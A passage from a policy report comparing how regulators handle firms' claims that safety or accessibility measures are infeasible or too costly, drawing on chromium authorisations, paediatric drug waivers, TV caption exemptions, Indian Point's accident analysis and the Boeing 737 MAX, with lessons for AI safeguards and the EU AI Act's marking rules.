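The EU is moving away from individual applications for chromium(VI) compounds. In 2025 ECHA proposed a restriction, a rule that applies the same conditions to every user. It would ban these compounds except in defined categories of use that keep workers' exposure and emissions below set limits. According to CDX, the Commission extended many existing chromium authorisations in 2026 to July 2030, which probably leaves time to agree on and introduce the new rule.

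A restriction would spare hundreds of firms from writing similar applications. It would also shift much of the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the risk is unacceptable. Firms would no longer have to prove individually that they lacked an alternative, so regulators would probably learn less about what each had tried. That trade-off makes sense for hundreds of plating companies, but less so for a handful of frontier AI developers, because a well-staffed regulator could read their applications one by one.

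The Commission has also been preparing a wider revision of REACH. It planned to propose one by the end of 2022 but had not done so three years later. *REACH Authorisation: Death by a Thousand Cuts?* (2023) covers the chromium trioxide judgment and the planned revision.

### Medicines that cannot be made for children

American law requires the makers of many new medicines to study them in children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can waive this requirement for several reasons. One is that the company made reasonable but unsuccessful attempts to produce a form of the medicine that a particular age group needs, such as a liquid for babies who cannot swallow tablets. The waiver then covers only the children who need that form.

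To claim that developing the formulation is infeasible, the company must submit documents explaining in detail why it cannot do so. Unusually, if the FDA grants the waiver, the law requires the agency to publish the company's submission promptly and in an easily accessible way, including on its website. Other chemists could then see what had failed and perhaps suggest an alternative.

Companies have hardly ever used this ground. FDA's *CDER Pediatric Waivers* gives totals up to the end of 2024.

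| Reason for the waiver | Times granted |
|---|---|
| Studies impossible or highly impracticable | 1,669 |
| Little added benefit, and few children likely to use the medicine | 194 |
| Probably unsafe for children | 119 |
| Probably both ineffective and unsafe | 44 |
| Probably ineffective | 21 |
| Reasonable attempts to make a children's formulation failed | 8 |

The FDA granted 2,060 waivers, so the formulation ground accounts for fewer than one in 250. The FDA says the reasons should add up to more than the number of waivers, because one waiver can have several reasons, but they add up to only 2,055.

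FDA's *Products Granted a Partial Waiver* lists seven products, one fewer than the official count. Two are forms of the HIV drug Invirase, for babies under four months. The others include Hysingla ER, a long-acting opioid, for children from seven to eleven, and Furoscix, a device that delivers a drug for fluid build-up in heart failure.

The published explanations should be the most valuable part of this procedure, but a legal duty to publish evidence achieves little if nobody checks that readers can find it. The text of the FDA's web page for these explanations, *Pediatric Formulations Unable to be Developed*, quotes the duty to publish but names no product or submission. It would not help a reader learn what Roche tried before it gave up on a version of Invirase for young babies.

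These waivers may be rare because drug makers usually succeed in making a children's formulation, or because they avoid a ground that would make their failed experiments public. They can also obtain a waiver on the much broader ground that the studies are impossible or highly impracticable, which doesn't carry the same duty to publish the company's file. Companies used that ground more than 200 times as often. Many of those claims must be sound, because some diseases hardly occur in children, which leaves too few patients for a study. Still, a regulator that requires publication for only one kind of infeasibility claim should expect some firms to describe their problem as another kind.

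When a company misses a deadline for its studies in children, the FDA sends it a letter and publishes the letter along with the company's reply, after removing some details, according to FDA's *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*. The publicity gives companies a reason to ask for more time before the deadline.

### Captions that a producer cannot afford

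American television programmes must carry captions for viewers who are deaf or hard of hearing. A producer can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for an exemption if captions would be "economically burdensome", which the law defines as a significant difficulty or expense. The FCC considers the cost of the captions, their effect on the producer's operations, the producer's financial resources and the type of operations it runs. It therefore takes account of ability to pay, which Britain's safety regulators refuse to consider. The difference is reasonable because missing captions exclude some viewers but do not put their lives at risk.

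FCC's *Required Information to Provide in Filing a Petition to be Exempt* is a useful example of how specific a demand for financial evidence can be. A producer must submit:

- at least two quotes for captioning the programme, less than a year old, with the annual cost of each
- income and expenses for the whole organisation over the last two years, not just for the programme
- current assets and liabilities at the end of each year
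- audited accounts, an accountant's compilation or, if it has neither, full tax returns
- proof that it asked the stations showing the programme for help, and also looked for sponsors
- a sworn statement that everything is true

The FCC publishes the petition and invites comments. Producers should remove sensitive details such as account numbers and can ask the FCC to keep other information confidential.

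Petitions for a captioning exemption don't cost much to prepare. The FCC's *Supporting Statement OMB 3060-0761 TV captioning* (2021) estimates that the agency receives about ten petitions a year and that each takes about ten hours, or roughly $660 of staff time if the producer prepares it in-house. Most of the evidence is already in the producer's accounts. A small AI company that said it could not afford a safeguard could submit similar records.

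### A mass exemption and its reversal

The requirement to caption all new non-exempt programmes took full effect at the start of 2006. CommLawBlog's *Permanent?* (2011) reports that many producers applied for exemptions shortly beforehand. In September 2006, FCC staff granted permanent exemptions to two religious organisations, Anglers for Christ Ministries and New Beginning Ministries. The staff then approved another 301 petitions using the same reasoning.

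Consumer groups objected within about a month and asked the FCC to suspend the exemptions while it considered their objections. The commissioners took five years to decide, and in October 2011 they reversed the first two exemptions and 296 of the others.

The FCC (2011) found that its staff had relied heavily on the organisations' non-profit status and had not considered whether the organisations had asked their stations for help. In the later cases, staff did not analyse each producer's circumstances and skipped the public notice that would have let others object. The commissioners also held that the two original exemptions should not have been permanent.

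The staff had presumed that a non-profit deserved an exemption if captions would "curtail other activities important to [its] mission". The commissioners called this standard unworkable. Any expense takes money from something else, so nearly every non-profit could meet the test. An AI developer can also truthfully say that engineers working on security have less time for research. To judge whether that is a good excuse, a regulator would need to know how much research the company would lose and what the security would achieve.

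Producers had until 18 January 2012 to reapply, and those who didn't had to start captioning the next day. By then, their viewers had gone more than five years without captions under exemptions that the FCC's commissioners considered invalid.

In 2012 the FCC told producers whose older petitions it had never decided to confirm or update their evidence by 5 July or withdraw, because their finances and the price of captioning might have changed (*Notice of Need To File Updated Information*, 2012). It later published a list of the petitions it had dismissed under this procedure.

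### One petition in detail

Gerald Bryant started JBTV, a Chicago music programme, as a hobby in 1986. His company asked for an exemption from captioning it on 30 December 2005. The FCC's *Gerald Bryant TV, Inc* (2014) records the evidence. The company had two captioning quotes, of about $52,000 and $49,000 a year. It had lost about $65,000 in 2011 and $141,000 in 2012, and both broadcasters that showed the programme had refused to help with captions.

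Groups representing deaf viewers suspected that the stated captioning costs were too high. But they accepted that even a smaller sum would add to the company's losses, and did not oppose an exemption of 12 to 18 months. The FCC granted a two-year exemption on 30 July 2014.

The process worked fairly well once the evidence was complete. The accounts were specific enough for opponents to examine, and the groups conceded the point the figures supported. The exemption was also temporary, because the producer's finances or the price of captioning might change.

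However, the FCC took more than eight and a half years to decide the company's petition, and a producer is exempt while its petition is pending. At the lower quote, captions for that period would have cost about $420,000, whereas a petition costs a few hundred dollars to prepare. JBTV's claim turned out to be justified, but a producer with a weak claim would have saved the same amount while it waited.

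Congress had already tried to shorten the delays. A 2010 law requires the FCC to act on a petition within six months unless it finds that it needs longer (FCC, *Interpretation of Economically Burdensome Standard*, 2012).

### Accessible products and the file in the drawer

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It requires products such as computers, smartphones and cash machines, and services such as online shops, to be usable by people with disabilities. A firm does not have to meet a requirement if doing so would change the basic nature of its product or impose a "disproportionate burden".

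The firm makes this judgement itself. Under the Act's chapter *Fundamental alteration of products or services and disproportionate burden to economic operators*, the firm must document its assessment, keep the results for five years and give the authorities a copy on request. It must also tell the authorities that it is relying on the exception for a specific product or service. The smallest firms have lighter duties, and those that deal in products need not document an assessment but must supply the relevant facts if asked.

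Better Regulation's *Annex VI Criteria for assessment of disproportionate burden* (2019) reproduces the criteria. A firm first compares the net cost of compliance with its overall costs, and can count items such as training staff or hiring accessibility experts. It must also weigh the costs against the benefits to people with disabilities. The Act does not say what ratio is too high. If accessibility would cost a firm €1 million and its overall costs are €50 million, the ratio is 2%, and the firm must decide for itself whether that is disproportionate.

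A firm that receives outside money to improve accessibility cannot then claim that the burden is disproportionate. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer that accepted government help with security could not then claim that security measures cost too much.

Service providers must redo the assessment at least every five years, and sooner if they change the service or the authorities ask. *Key EU Accessibility Act exemptions and the challenges they pose*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that technology may make compliance much easier in the meantime. Five years would be far too long for an AI safeguard, given how quickly the running cost of Anthropic's filters fell.

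The Act does not require anyone to publish these assessments, so competitors and disabled customers cannot easily challenge them, and researchers cannot count how many firms rely on the exception or judge how good their reasons are. The authorities can see who has claimed the exception and ask for the files, but they have to choose which claims to check. If they rarely ask, a firm has little reason to do the assessment carefully.

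### How the four procedures compare

| | REACH | Children's medicines | Captions | Accessibility Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission, after two expert committees | FDA | FCC | The firm, subject to checks |
| Main evidence | Exposure data, alternatives and a socio-economic analysis | Documents on why the firm cannot make the formulation | Quotes, two years of accounts and a sworn statement | The firm's own assessment |
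| What the public should see | Applications and decisions without trade secrets | The successful applicant's submission | Petitions, comments and decisions | Nothing by default |
| Delay | Often years | Usually decided when the FDA approves the medicine | Six-month target, but over eight years for JBTV | None |
| Cost to the applicant | High; for a large firm, ECHA's fee alone is tens of thousands of euros | Mostly the attempts to make the formulation | About ten hours of work | Preparing and updating the assessment |
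| Refusals | Some, along with withdrawals and partial grants | At most 16% of waiver requests on all grounds | 298 exemptions reversed in 2011; other petitions dismissed | No application to refuse |

The figures in the last row measure different things. The 16% for medicines is an upper limit, because it includes requests that the FDA had not yet decided. Many of the caption cases ended without a decision on cost. For example, Next TV's *FCC Denies Closed Captioning Exemptions* reports that the FCC once dismissed 16 petitions because the producers had not supplied all the information it requested.

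Caption petitions provide the best evidence relative to their cost, but their claims are easier to prove because past losses and signed quotes are simple to check. A REACH applicant has to show that no suitable alternative exists, which takes more research and is easier to dispute. An AI developer's claim that it cannot afford a filter resembles a caption petition, whereas a claim that nobody knows how to stop state-backed thieves is closer to a REACH application. A regulator that used one form for both claims would require too much evidence for the first or too little for the second.

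Under both REACH and the caption rules, an applicant can benefit from a slow decision, which is a more serious weakness. Making the applicant stop at once would be harsh when its claim is sound and the regulator caused the delay. But the regulator could require interim protection from the day of the application and quickly dismiss applications that lack the required evidence. When the FCC dismissed those 16 petitions, it gave the producers 90 days to add captions.

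## How has disclosure worked in nuclear power and aviation?

Severe nuclear accidents and plane crashes are so rare that nobody can count the ones a safety measure prevents. A firm that calls the measure too expensive therefore has to estimate its benefit as well as its cost. Owners of American nuclear plants publish both estimates when they apply to run a plant for longer. New York State spent years contesting the estimates for the Indian Point plant, and its challenge succeeded but did not lead the regulator to order any improvement to the plant. Boeing gave its estimate for the 737 MAX's cockpit alerts only to the regulator, and the public learned of it after two crashes had killed 346 people. The disclosures about Boeing helped to change the law.

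### How a nuclear plant prices safety improvements

An American nuclear plant's first licence lasts 40 years, and the owner can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for 20 more. Environmental law requires the agency to consider alternatives before major decisions. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled that these alternatives include ways to reduce the harm from severe accidents. An owner seeking renewal therefore submits an analysis of severe accident mitigation alternatives (SAMA), unless the NRC has already considered them for that plant.

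The owner starts with a model of how the reactor core could be damaged and how often. It lists possible improvements, such as a flood alarm, a portable generator or a new emergency procedure, and discards those that the plant already has or that would cost more than eliminating all the risk would be worth. It estimates how much each remaining improvement would reduce the risk. It then uses a second computer model to predict where the wind would carry the radioactive material, how much radiation people within 50 miles would receive, and what evacuation and clean-up would cost.

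The owner then converts the avoided harm to money. Leaving out damage to the plant itself, the benefit of an improvement is

benefit = A × (2,000 × D + E)

where D is the yearly radiation dose the improvement would avert, added up over everyone exposed and measured in person-rem, and E is the yearly economic loss it would avert outside the plant. Both are averages that allow for how unlikely an accident is. For many years the NRC valued a person-rem at $2,000, a figure it later more than doubled. A converts a yearly benefit into a single sum today. For 20 years at an interest rate of 7%, A is about 10.76.

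The owner publishes the analysis, and NRC staff review it in an environmental statement that anyone can comment on. A state or local group can also demand a hearing before a panel of the agency's judges. But the industry helped write the method. NRC's exhibit list for one licence renewal case includes a November 2005 guide to these analyses from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association.

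### One improvement at Indian Point

Indian Point had two working reactors on the Hudson River north of New York City. In 2007 the plant's owner, Entergy, applied to renew the reactors' licences. Entergy first estimated the expected dose from severe accidents at Unit 2 at about 22 person-rem a year. In 2009 it redid the analysis with different weather data, and the estimate rose to about 87.

Using the first figure, an improvement that removed a tenth of this risk would avert 2.2 person-rem a year, which is worth about $47,000 over 20 years. Using the second, the same improvement would be worth about $187,000, though neither the reactor nor the price of the improvement had changed. Based on the radiation dose alone, an owner could have rejected a $100,000 measure using the first figure and accepted it using the second.

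Now suppose that economic losses outside the plant average $200,000 a year. Preventing a tenth of them would add $215,000 to the benefit, for a total of about $402,000, so an improvement that cost $500,000 would fail the test. But if higher costs for cleaning up a city raised the average losses to $400,000 a year, the total benefit would be about $618,000 and the improvement would pass. The cost of clean-up can therefore determine the result even when everyone agrees on what the improvement would cost.

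### New York's challenge

New York's attorney general challenged this part of the calculation, arguing that Entergy had not accurately modelled the cost of decontaminating a region that includes New York City, according to Long Island Exchange's *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision by Federal NRC Commissioners to Require Re-Analysis*. NRC staff nevertheless accepted the analysis in their 2010 final environmental statement.

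The disputed inputs were mostly default values. Entergy had taken the cost and duration of decontamination from a sample problem for the software, which drew on an older NRC study of reactor risks. These values implied that workers could clean even heavily contaminated areas in about four months. New York objected that nobody could identify a primary source for the costs. It also complained that the judges had not discussed an NRC-commissioned study of what a severe accident at Indian Point would cost.

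Entergy replied that the values had a rational basis, and its side pointed out that other plants had used them in their applications. The second argument is weak because reusing values does not test whether they are correct.

New York needed considerable resources to make its case. It submitted expert testimony, reports, legal briefs and more than 100 exhibits. According to a filing by the State of New York, Entergy tried to have parts of this evidence excluded, with the support of the NRC's staff. Entergy (2012) then answered with a detailed statement and its own expert witnesses. The state lost before the NRC's judges in 2013 and appealed to the agency's commissioners.

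In May 2016 the commissioners unanimously reversed the ruling. According to Daily Voice, they found that the staff's analysis violated environmental law and told the staff to redo it. The reversal was unusual because, as the commissioners noted, they normally leave such factual questions to the judges.

The attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, said the commissioners had agreed that Entergy and the NRC's staff had "systematically undercounted" the costs of an accident. This slightly overstates the decision. The order to redo the analysis meant that the first one was inadequate, but it did not establish that New York's own figures were right.

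### What changed at the plant

New York could win the argument about costs without getting any improvement installed. The NRC's licence renewal rules concern how a plant will manage ageing equipment. The NRC's position is that it need not make renewal conditional on improvements unrelated to ageing, even if their benefits exceed their costs. New York also contested this. In 2011 the judges ruled that NRC staff had not adequately justified renewing the licences without requiring improvements that already appeared to be worth their cost. The judges called for a better explanation or fuller cost estimates, but again did not require the improvements themselves.

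Riverkeeper, an environmental group that had also opposed the plant, signed an agreement with Entergy and the state on licence renewal and closure on 9 January 2017, eight months after the commissioners' decision (Riverkeeper, 2020). Unit 2 shut down in April 2020 and Unit 3 a year later. Entergy blamed low electricity prices, and the state had several other ways to obstruct the plant, including refusing it a water permit, so the closure cannot be attributed to the cost dispute.

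The agreement also made most improvements much less valuable. With three years left to run instead of 20, A falls from 10.76 to about 2.7, and the improvement worth $402,000 is worth about $101,000. There was therefore far less reason to act on the analysis by the time NRC staff had to correct it. AI models also have short working lives, so a developer could say that a safeguard is not worth installing on a model it will soon retire. That would be a reasonable argument against adding a filter on customers' requests, but a poor one against protecting the model's weights, because a thief can keep using them after the developer has stopped.

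### When an updated aircraft may skip a newer rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tightens its design standards as it learns from accidents. When a manufacturer updates an old aircraft, the FAA's changed product rule determines which standards the updated aircraft must meet. After a significant change, every area the change affects must meet the latest standards unless meeting them would not contribute materially to safety or would be impractical. In those cases, and in areas the change does not affect, the manufacturer can use an older standard.

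The last exception is an infeasibility claim. FAA guidance calls compliance impractical if it would require a substantial increase in spending for a very small increase in safety. This resembles the British test of gross disproportion, but the guidance doesn't give even a rule of thumb for how far the cost must exceed the benefit. A good argument for some such exception is that if every update had to meet every new standard, a manufacturer might leave an old design unchanged, and its passengers would get none of the improvements.

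The FAA first approved the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative. Boeing listed 201 significant changes from the previous version. In July 2012 the FAA decided that together they made a significant change to the whole aircraft, so the MAX had to meet the latest standards unless Boeing qualified for an exception.

One of those standards covers crew alerting, the lights, sounds and messages that alert pilots when something has gone wrong. Urgent alerts must reach pilots through at least two senses, and pilots must be able to suppress false alerts that distract them. Boeing had put such a system, called EICAS, in its new aircraft since the early 1980s. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner without it.

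### Boeing's "cost story"

Boeing was planning its case for an exception before it had a final cost estimate. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX quotes an internal presentation from 14 June 2012. The presentation acknowledged that the 737's alerts would not meet the latest rule and proposed arguing that compliance was impractical. It said the programme needed help from Boeing's finance staff on "how to structure our cost story", and it called for support from the company's authorised representatives, Boeing employees appointed to act for the FAA.

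The estimate Boeing eventually gave the FAA was "greater than $10 billion" in 2013 dollars. According to the Seattle Times' *Boeing pushed FAA to relax 737 MAX certification requirements for crew alerts*, Boeing also cited the 321 million hours the 737 had flown by 2011. Crew alerting had played a part in three fatal crashes in the previous ten years, but Boeing said it had since fixed the specific problem in each. It also argued that pilots who moved between the MAX and the about 6,400 older 737s in service might be confused if the alerts differed.

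In February 2014 the FAA recorded that it might disagree with Boeing about the supporting rationale. In April it accepted Boeing's argument anyway and excused the 737 MAX from four clauses of the rule.

Boeing asked for an "exception" under the changed product rule, which involved no public notice, so outsiders had no chance to object. If it had asked for an "exemption" instead, the FAA would have had to announce the request and invite comments. Pilots' unions, accident investigators and Boeing's rival Airbus could all have said something useful about the cost or the benefit.

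### Was $10 billion too much?

A rough calculation suggests that the decision depended on whether the estimate was right. The three earlier crashes killed 218 people. At the roughly $9 million per life that the US transport department used at the time, preventing all three would have been worth about $2 billion. A $10 billion upgrade would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test by a factor of five, but a $1.5 billion upgrade would pass. Under the British test with a disproportion factor of 10, even a $10 billion cost would not have justified refusing the upgrade. The true benefit could be lower, because Boeing had already fixed some of the problems, or higher, because it expected to sell thousands of aircraft that would fly for decades.

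Readers could have questioned the total without access to Boeing's accounts. It covered redesign, training and documentation, and Boeing said 75,000 pilots used the existing alerts. If retraining cost $20,000 a pilot, training would come to $1.5 billion, leaving more than $8.5 billion to be explained by redesign and documentation. Airlines would have paid for much of the training, so Boeing could not have counted that share under HSE's rules.

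Boeing also had a financial reason to avoid new training. Under a 2011 contract, it had to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million. The contract would have been useful evidence for the FAA because it showed the rough price one airline put on extra training and how much Boeing would gain if the FAA accepted its claim.

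MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, independently reviewed the decision in a March 2022 report to the FAA. It was sceptical of the $10 billion estimate, noting that this could pay for developing an entirely new aircraft. It concluded that the estimate "was not something that could be effectively evaluated by the FAA", according to AviationPros' *As Boeing Pushes for Exemption for MAX 10, Report to FAA Critiques* (2022).

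An FAA safety engineer told the Seattle Times that Boeing's case was "not a totally invalid argument" and that forcing a huge change with no big gain in safety made little sense. He may have been right, but the FAA accepted Boeing's claim without being able to check the most important number in it.

### How the estimate became public

A MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The Seattle Times published the $10 billion figure in October 2019, after reviewing the relevant parts of Boeing's submission. Asked about the decision, the FAA listed several factors it considers, such as an aircraft's service record, but did not mention cost. The 2012 presentation became public in 2020, when the House committee published its findings. MITRE's review was an internal document until the Seattle Times put it online.

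Outsiders therefore got their information from journalists, their sources and a congressional investigation. These are not dependable ways to check an infeasibility claim, and the journalists, their sources and Congress became interested only after people had died.

By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, almost twice what it estimated full compliance would cost. The comparison is fair only if the newer alerts would have prevented the crashes.

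### What investigators concluded about crew alerting

Both accidents began with a faulty sensor, not with the alerts. On each flight, the sensor misread the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This triggered MCAS, new flight control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had told pilots almost nothing about MCAS.

The bad sensor also set off false warnings. Throughout both flights, a stick shaker vibrated the captain's controls to signal a stall that was not happening, and the pilots had no way to turn it off. The clauses from which the FAA had excused the MAX include one that requires a way to suppress false alerts like this, which is the most direct connection between the exception and the crashes.

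The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, wrote in September 2019 that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload and make it harder to find the right procedure. It criticised Boeing for not testing how crews would cope with so many warnings. These comments do not show that a compliant system would have saved the aircraft. The House committee reported only that some experts believed EICAS might have reduced the pilots' confusion.

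MITRE went further and called the exception "a critical link" in the events that led to the accidents. It argued mainly that new alerts would have required simulator training, so Boeing would no longer have had a reason to play down MCAS to avoid it. FAA engineers might then have examined the software more closely and noticed that it relied on a single sensor. I find this plausible, given how hard Boeing worked to avoid simulator training. But it depends on several people making better decisions than they did, and no investigator can test whether they would have.

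Two other reviews looked at the certification process more broadly. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the process did not adequately consider how the aircraft's many changes would interact. A committee set up by the transport department reported that experts did not think certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

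Boeing's argument from experience was also weak because changes can interact. Boeing told the FAA there was no reason to expect the new 737's accident rate to differ significantly from the previous model's, but most of the safe flight hours behind that claim came from aircraft without MCAS. An AI developer that cited an older model's good record to avoid a new safeguard would be making a similar argument, and a reviewer should ask what the new model can do that the old one could not.

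### What Congress did

In December 2020 Congress required any airliner certified more than two years later to have a modern crew-alerting system. The law's drafters meant the Boeing 737 MAX to avoid this requirement. According to AviationPros' *Boeing May Ask Congress To Extend MAX 10 Exemption from Safety Rule*, they expected the last version, the MAX 10, to be approved before the deadline.

In 2022 Boeing needed Congress to extend a deadline so that the MAX 10 could be certified without meeting a rule on cockpit alerts. The debate was better informed than the FAA's internal debate in 2014. Boeing argued that different alerts in the MAX 10 would confuse pilots who also flew other MAX models. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer, and Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer, gave a Senate committee a proposal for a cheaper upgrade that would meet the rule without matching Boeing's newest cockpits.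 European and Canadian regulators had already insisted on improvements to the MAX 10. An FAA safety engineer thought there might be a good case for an extension, but wanted a formal public process instead of "lobbying behind the scenes".

In December 2022 Congress gave Boeing much of what it wanted, with conditions. The U.S. Code's *Flight crew alerting* section exempts any aircraft whose maker applied for certification before 27 December 2020, which covers the MAX 10. But every MAX must eventually have two improvements or their equivalents: an extra estimate of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, so that a single faulty sensor is less dangerous, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. AirInsight attributes this requirement to an amendment by Senator Maria Cantwell.

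Under a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 49 Transportation*, Boeing must pay for the improvements. In its estimate, Boeing had expected airlines to share the cost of full compliance, so the law also clarified who would pay.

The deadlines run from the MAX 10's certification, which the FAA announced on 20 October 2026, as KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports. From October 2027, the FAA may not approve a newly built MAX without the improvements. From October 2029, more than ten years after the second crash, nobody may fly a MAX without them, under the plan in FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025).

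The compromise revealed a gap in Boeing's original claim. The $10 billion figure was the cost of complying fully with the alerting rule, so the FAA could not use it to work out the cost of letting pilots silence one false alarm. A developer that says a package of safeguards is too expensive should give the cost of each part, because the regulator may be able to require the most useful ones.

### The exception survives

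Congress also asked for a study of whether the FAA should formally and publicly document every exception like Boeing's. MITRE advised against it, estimating that the FAA would need six more employees. It also said it could not identify any safety benefit, which is hard to reconcile with its finding that the FAA could not evaluate Boeing's estimate. If the agency lacks the expertise to test an estimate, publishing it is a cheap way to get help. MITRE preferred that the FAA identify the standards most critical to safety and negotiate each one more strictly.

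Regulators from several countries considered abolishing the "impractical" exception. Most supported this, according to the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Recommendations* (2022), but a few worried that their own laws would make it difficult to grant exemptions instead. Another proposal was to replace the cost-based test with one based on "level of effort", perhaps with public review. The group did not reach a consensus on either idea.

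FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) came next, from a committee made up mainly of manufacturers and trade associations. Most of its 14 recommendations concern definitions and guidance, and none would abolish the exception. The committee left open how much detail about past changes the public should see.

### What outsiders needed

| | Indian Point | 737 MAX |
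|---|---|---|
| Who saw the estimates before the decision | Anyone | Boeing and the FAA |
| Who could object beforehand | Anyone could comment; New York and others could seek a hearing | Nobody outside |
| How the weakness came to light | New York's experts examined the inputs | Leaked documents, a congressional investigation and MITRE's review |
| Time taken | Nine years from the application to the commissioners' decision | Five and a half years from the FAA's approval to the first press report |
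| Result | An order to redo the analysis | A law requiring two improvements to every MAX |

The different outcomes in the last row reflect who had the power to act, not an advantage of secrecy. The NRC's commissioners were judging whether an analysis was adequate, while Congress could change what an aircraft must have. Congress also acted after 346 deaths, which gave it a motive that no published estimate could have given it.

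Publication let New York find a weak assumption at Indian Point before any accident. The total alone would have been useless to the state. It needed the inputs, experts who understood the model, lawyers to keep the experts' evidence in the case, and a right of appeal when the first judges disagreed. Few local groups could have paid for all this. A regulator that wants useful challenges may have to fund some of them, or employ people who can make the same checks.

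New York's biggest problem was that its challenge took nine years. A challenge that long can still matter for a nuclear plant, which runs for decades, although this one hardly mattered in the end. A frontier AI model may be obsolete within a year or two, so an outsider who wanted to dispute a developer's cost estimate would need to see the assumptions when the developer applied for an exemption. The regulator would then have to answer within weeks.

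## What can regulators require of AI developers today?

None of the main AI safety laws in the EU, the United States or Australia routinely requires developers to file a cost estimate when they call a safeguard infeasible. Australia's online safety regulator can demand a report on infeasibility, but only for safeguards against material such as child abuse images. The EU can demand a much wider range of records from developers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine those that refuse. American state laws depend mostly on what developers choose to write in their own safety policies.

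### A duty that depends on feasibility

The closest AI parallel to other industries' infeasibility claims arises under Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them, and to give people a way to detect the marks. A company might hide a watermark in an image or attach metadata, a label stored in the file that is cheap to add but easy to remove.

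The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. A robust mark still works after someone crops the image or tries to erase the mark, and an interoperable one works across different companies' systems. But the law requires these qualities only as far as is technically feasible, taking account of the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. The duty now covers both new and existing systems, so providers can no longer cite the transition period as a reason they need more time.

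### What "technically feasible" means

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, define a feasible solution as one that a provider can implement with currently available technology, methods and engineering practices. A provider need not use a technique that nobody has developed yet or that is not on the market. Feasibility is "an objective notion", so it does not depend on a particular provider's resources or abilities.

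Like the May draft, the final text treats feasibility as objective. According to a note by the law firm Covington, no single marking technique met all four requirements under the draft, so providers would have had to combine several. But the final guidelines allow a single technique if it is good enough.

Under the definition, a provider must be able to implement the solution "within the specific technical architecture and operational environment concerned", but the provider usually chose that architecture. A company could design a system that is hard to watermark and then truthfully say that watermarking it is infeasible. An authority should therefore ask whether the company considered marking when it designed the system, for the same reason that Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider safety before training.

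The guidelines define the state of the art as technology that people in the field accept as good practice. This need not include experimental research, so providers don't have to adopt every promising new technique. But the definition also creates the circularity that came up with Karnofsky's remarks about existing practice, because companies that all avoid an expensive technique may keep it from becoming accepted practice. A separate code of practice on marking, which the Commission has assessed as adequate, partly solves this by giving authorities a benchmark that doesn't depend on each provider's own practice.

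### When cost counts

Under the guidelines, the cost of marking may be disproportionate when marking would do little to help people recognise AI-generated content. The guidelines give three narrow cases.

Less robust metadata may be enough for a generative system built into a physical product, such as a car's navigation system, if the output cannot leave the product, because such output is unlikely to deceive anyone. In some industrial and business systems, providers may not need to mark the output at all, but only if it is strictly technical, a limited group of professionals within the organisations concerned will see it, and safeguards stop people from using it outside. Content that a video game generates and discards immediately may be exempt if marking it is not technically feasible and players know that AI made it.

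In each case, the exemption depends mainly on the low risk of deception. The guidelines don't specify how far the cost must exceed the benefit, whereas HSE has rules of thumb for gross disproportion. A company that runs a public image generator would struggle to fit any of the three cases, however expensive its watermark. It could still argue in court for a wider exemption, because the guidelines are not binding and the Act mentions cost without these limits.

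| What the provider claims | Does it excuse weaker marking? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has the technology | Yes, if that is true of the type of system concerned |
| It needs more time | No longer; the transition for older systems ended on 2 December 2026 |
| Marking costs more than it is worth | In narrow cases with little risk of deception |
| It cannot afford marking | No, though the maximum fine is lower for a small firm |
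| Its rivals do not use the technique | Not by itself, though wide rejection may suggest that the technique is not yet accepted practice |

### What a provider must document

The guidelines do not require a provider to file a cost estimate or get permission before it relies on a claim that a measure is infeasible. What the provider must explain depends largely on whether it has signed the code of practice on marking.

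Authorities will mainly check whether a signatory has done what the code says. A signatory that opts out of a section loses this advantage for that section. A provider that has not signed must show by other means that it complies, and the Commission expects it to explain how, for example by comparing its measures with those in the code and identifying the gaps. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its marking technology.

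This comparison could be a useful starting point for checking an infeasibility claim. If the code includes a robust watermark and the provider uses only metadata, an authority can see the gap and ask for test results and supplier quotes. But the authority has to ask for this evidence, as under the European Accessibility Act. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities will do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible for a few categories, including systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as many of the best-known chatbots.

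A provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized firm, the lower limit applies. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €5 million up to €150,000. The Act thus adjusts the penalty to a firm's size, even though size does not affect what is feasible.

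The words "technically feasible" will matter more from December 2027, when the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, begin to apply. Providers of these systems will have to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Their technical documentation must also record decisions about trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopted to comply. A provider that chose a weaker safeguard because a stronger one made the system too slow should have to record that reason. Such documentation is closer to an evidence file than anything Article 50(2) requires, although the law does not specifically require cost figures.

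### The EU's code for the most capable models

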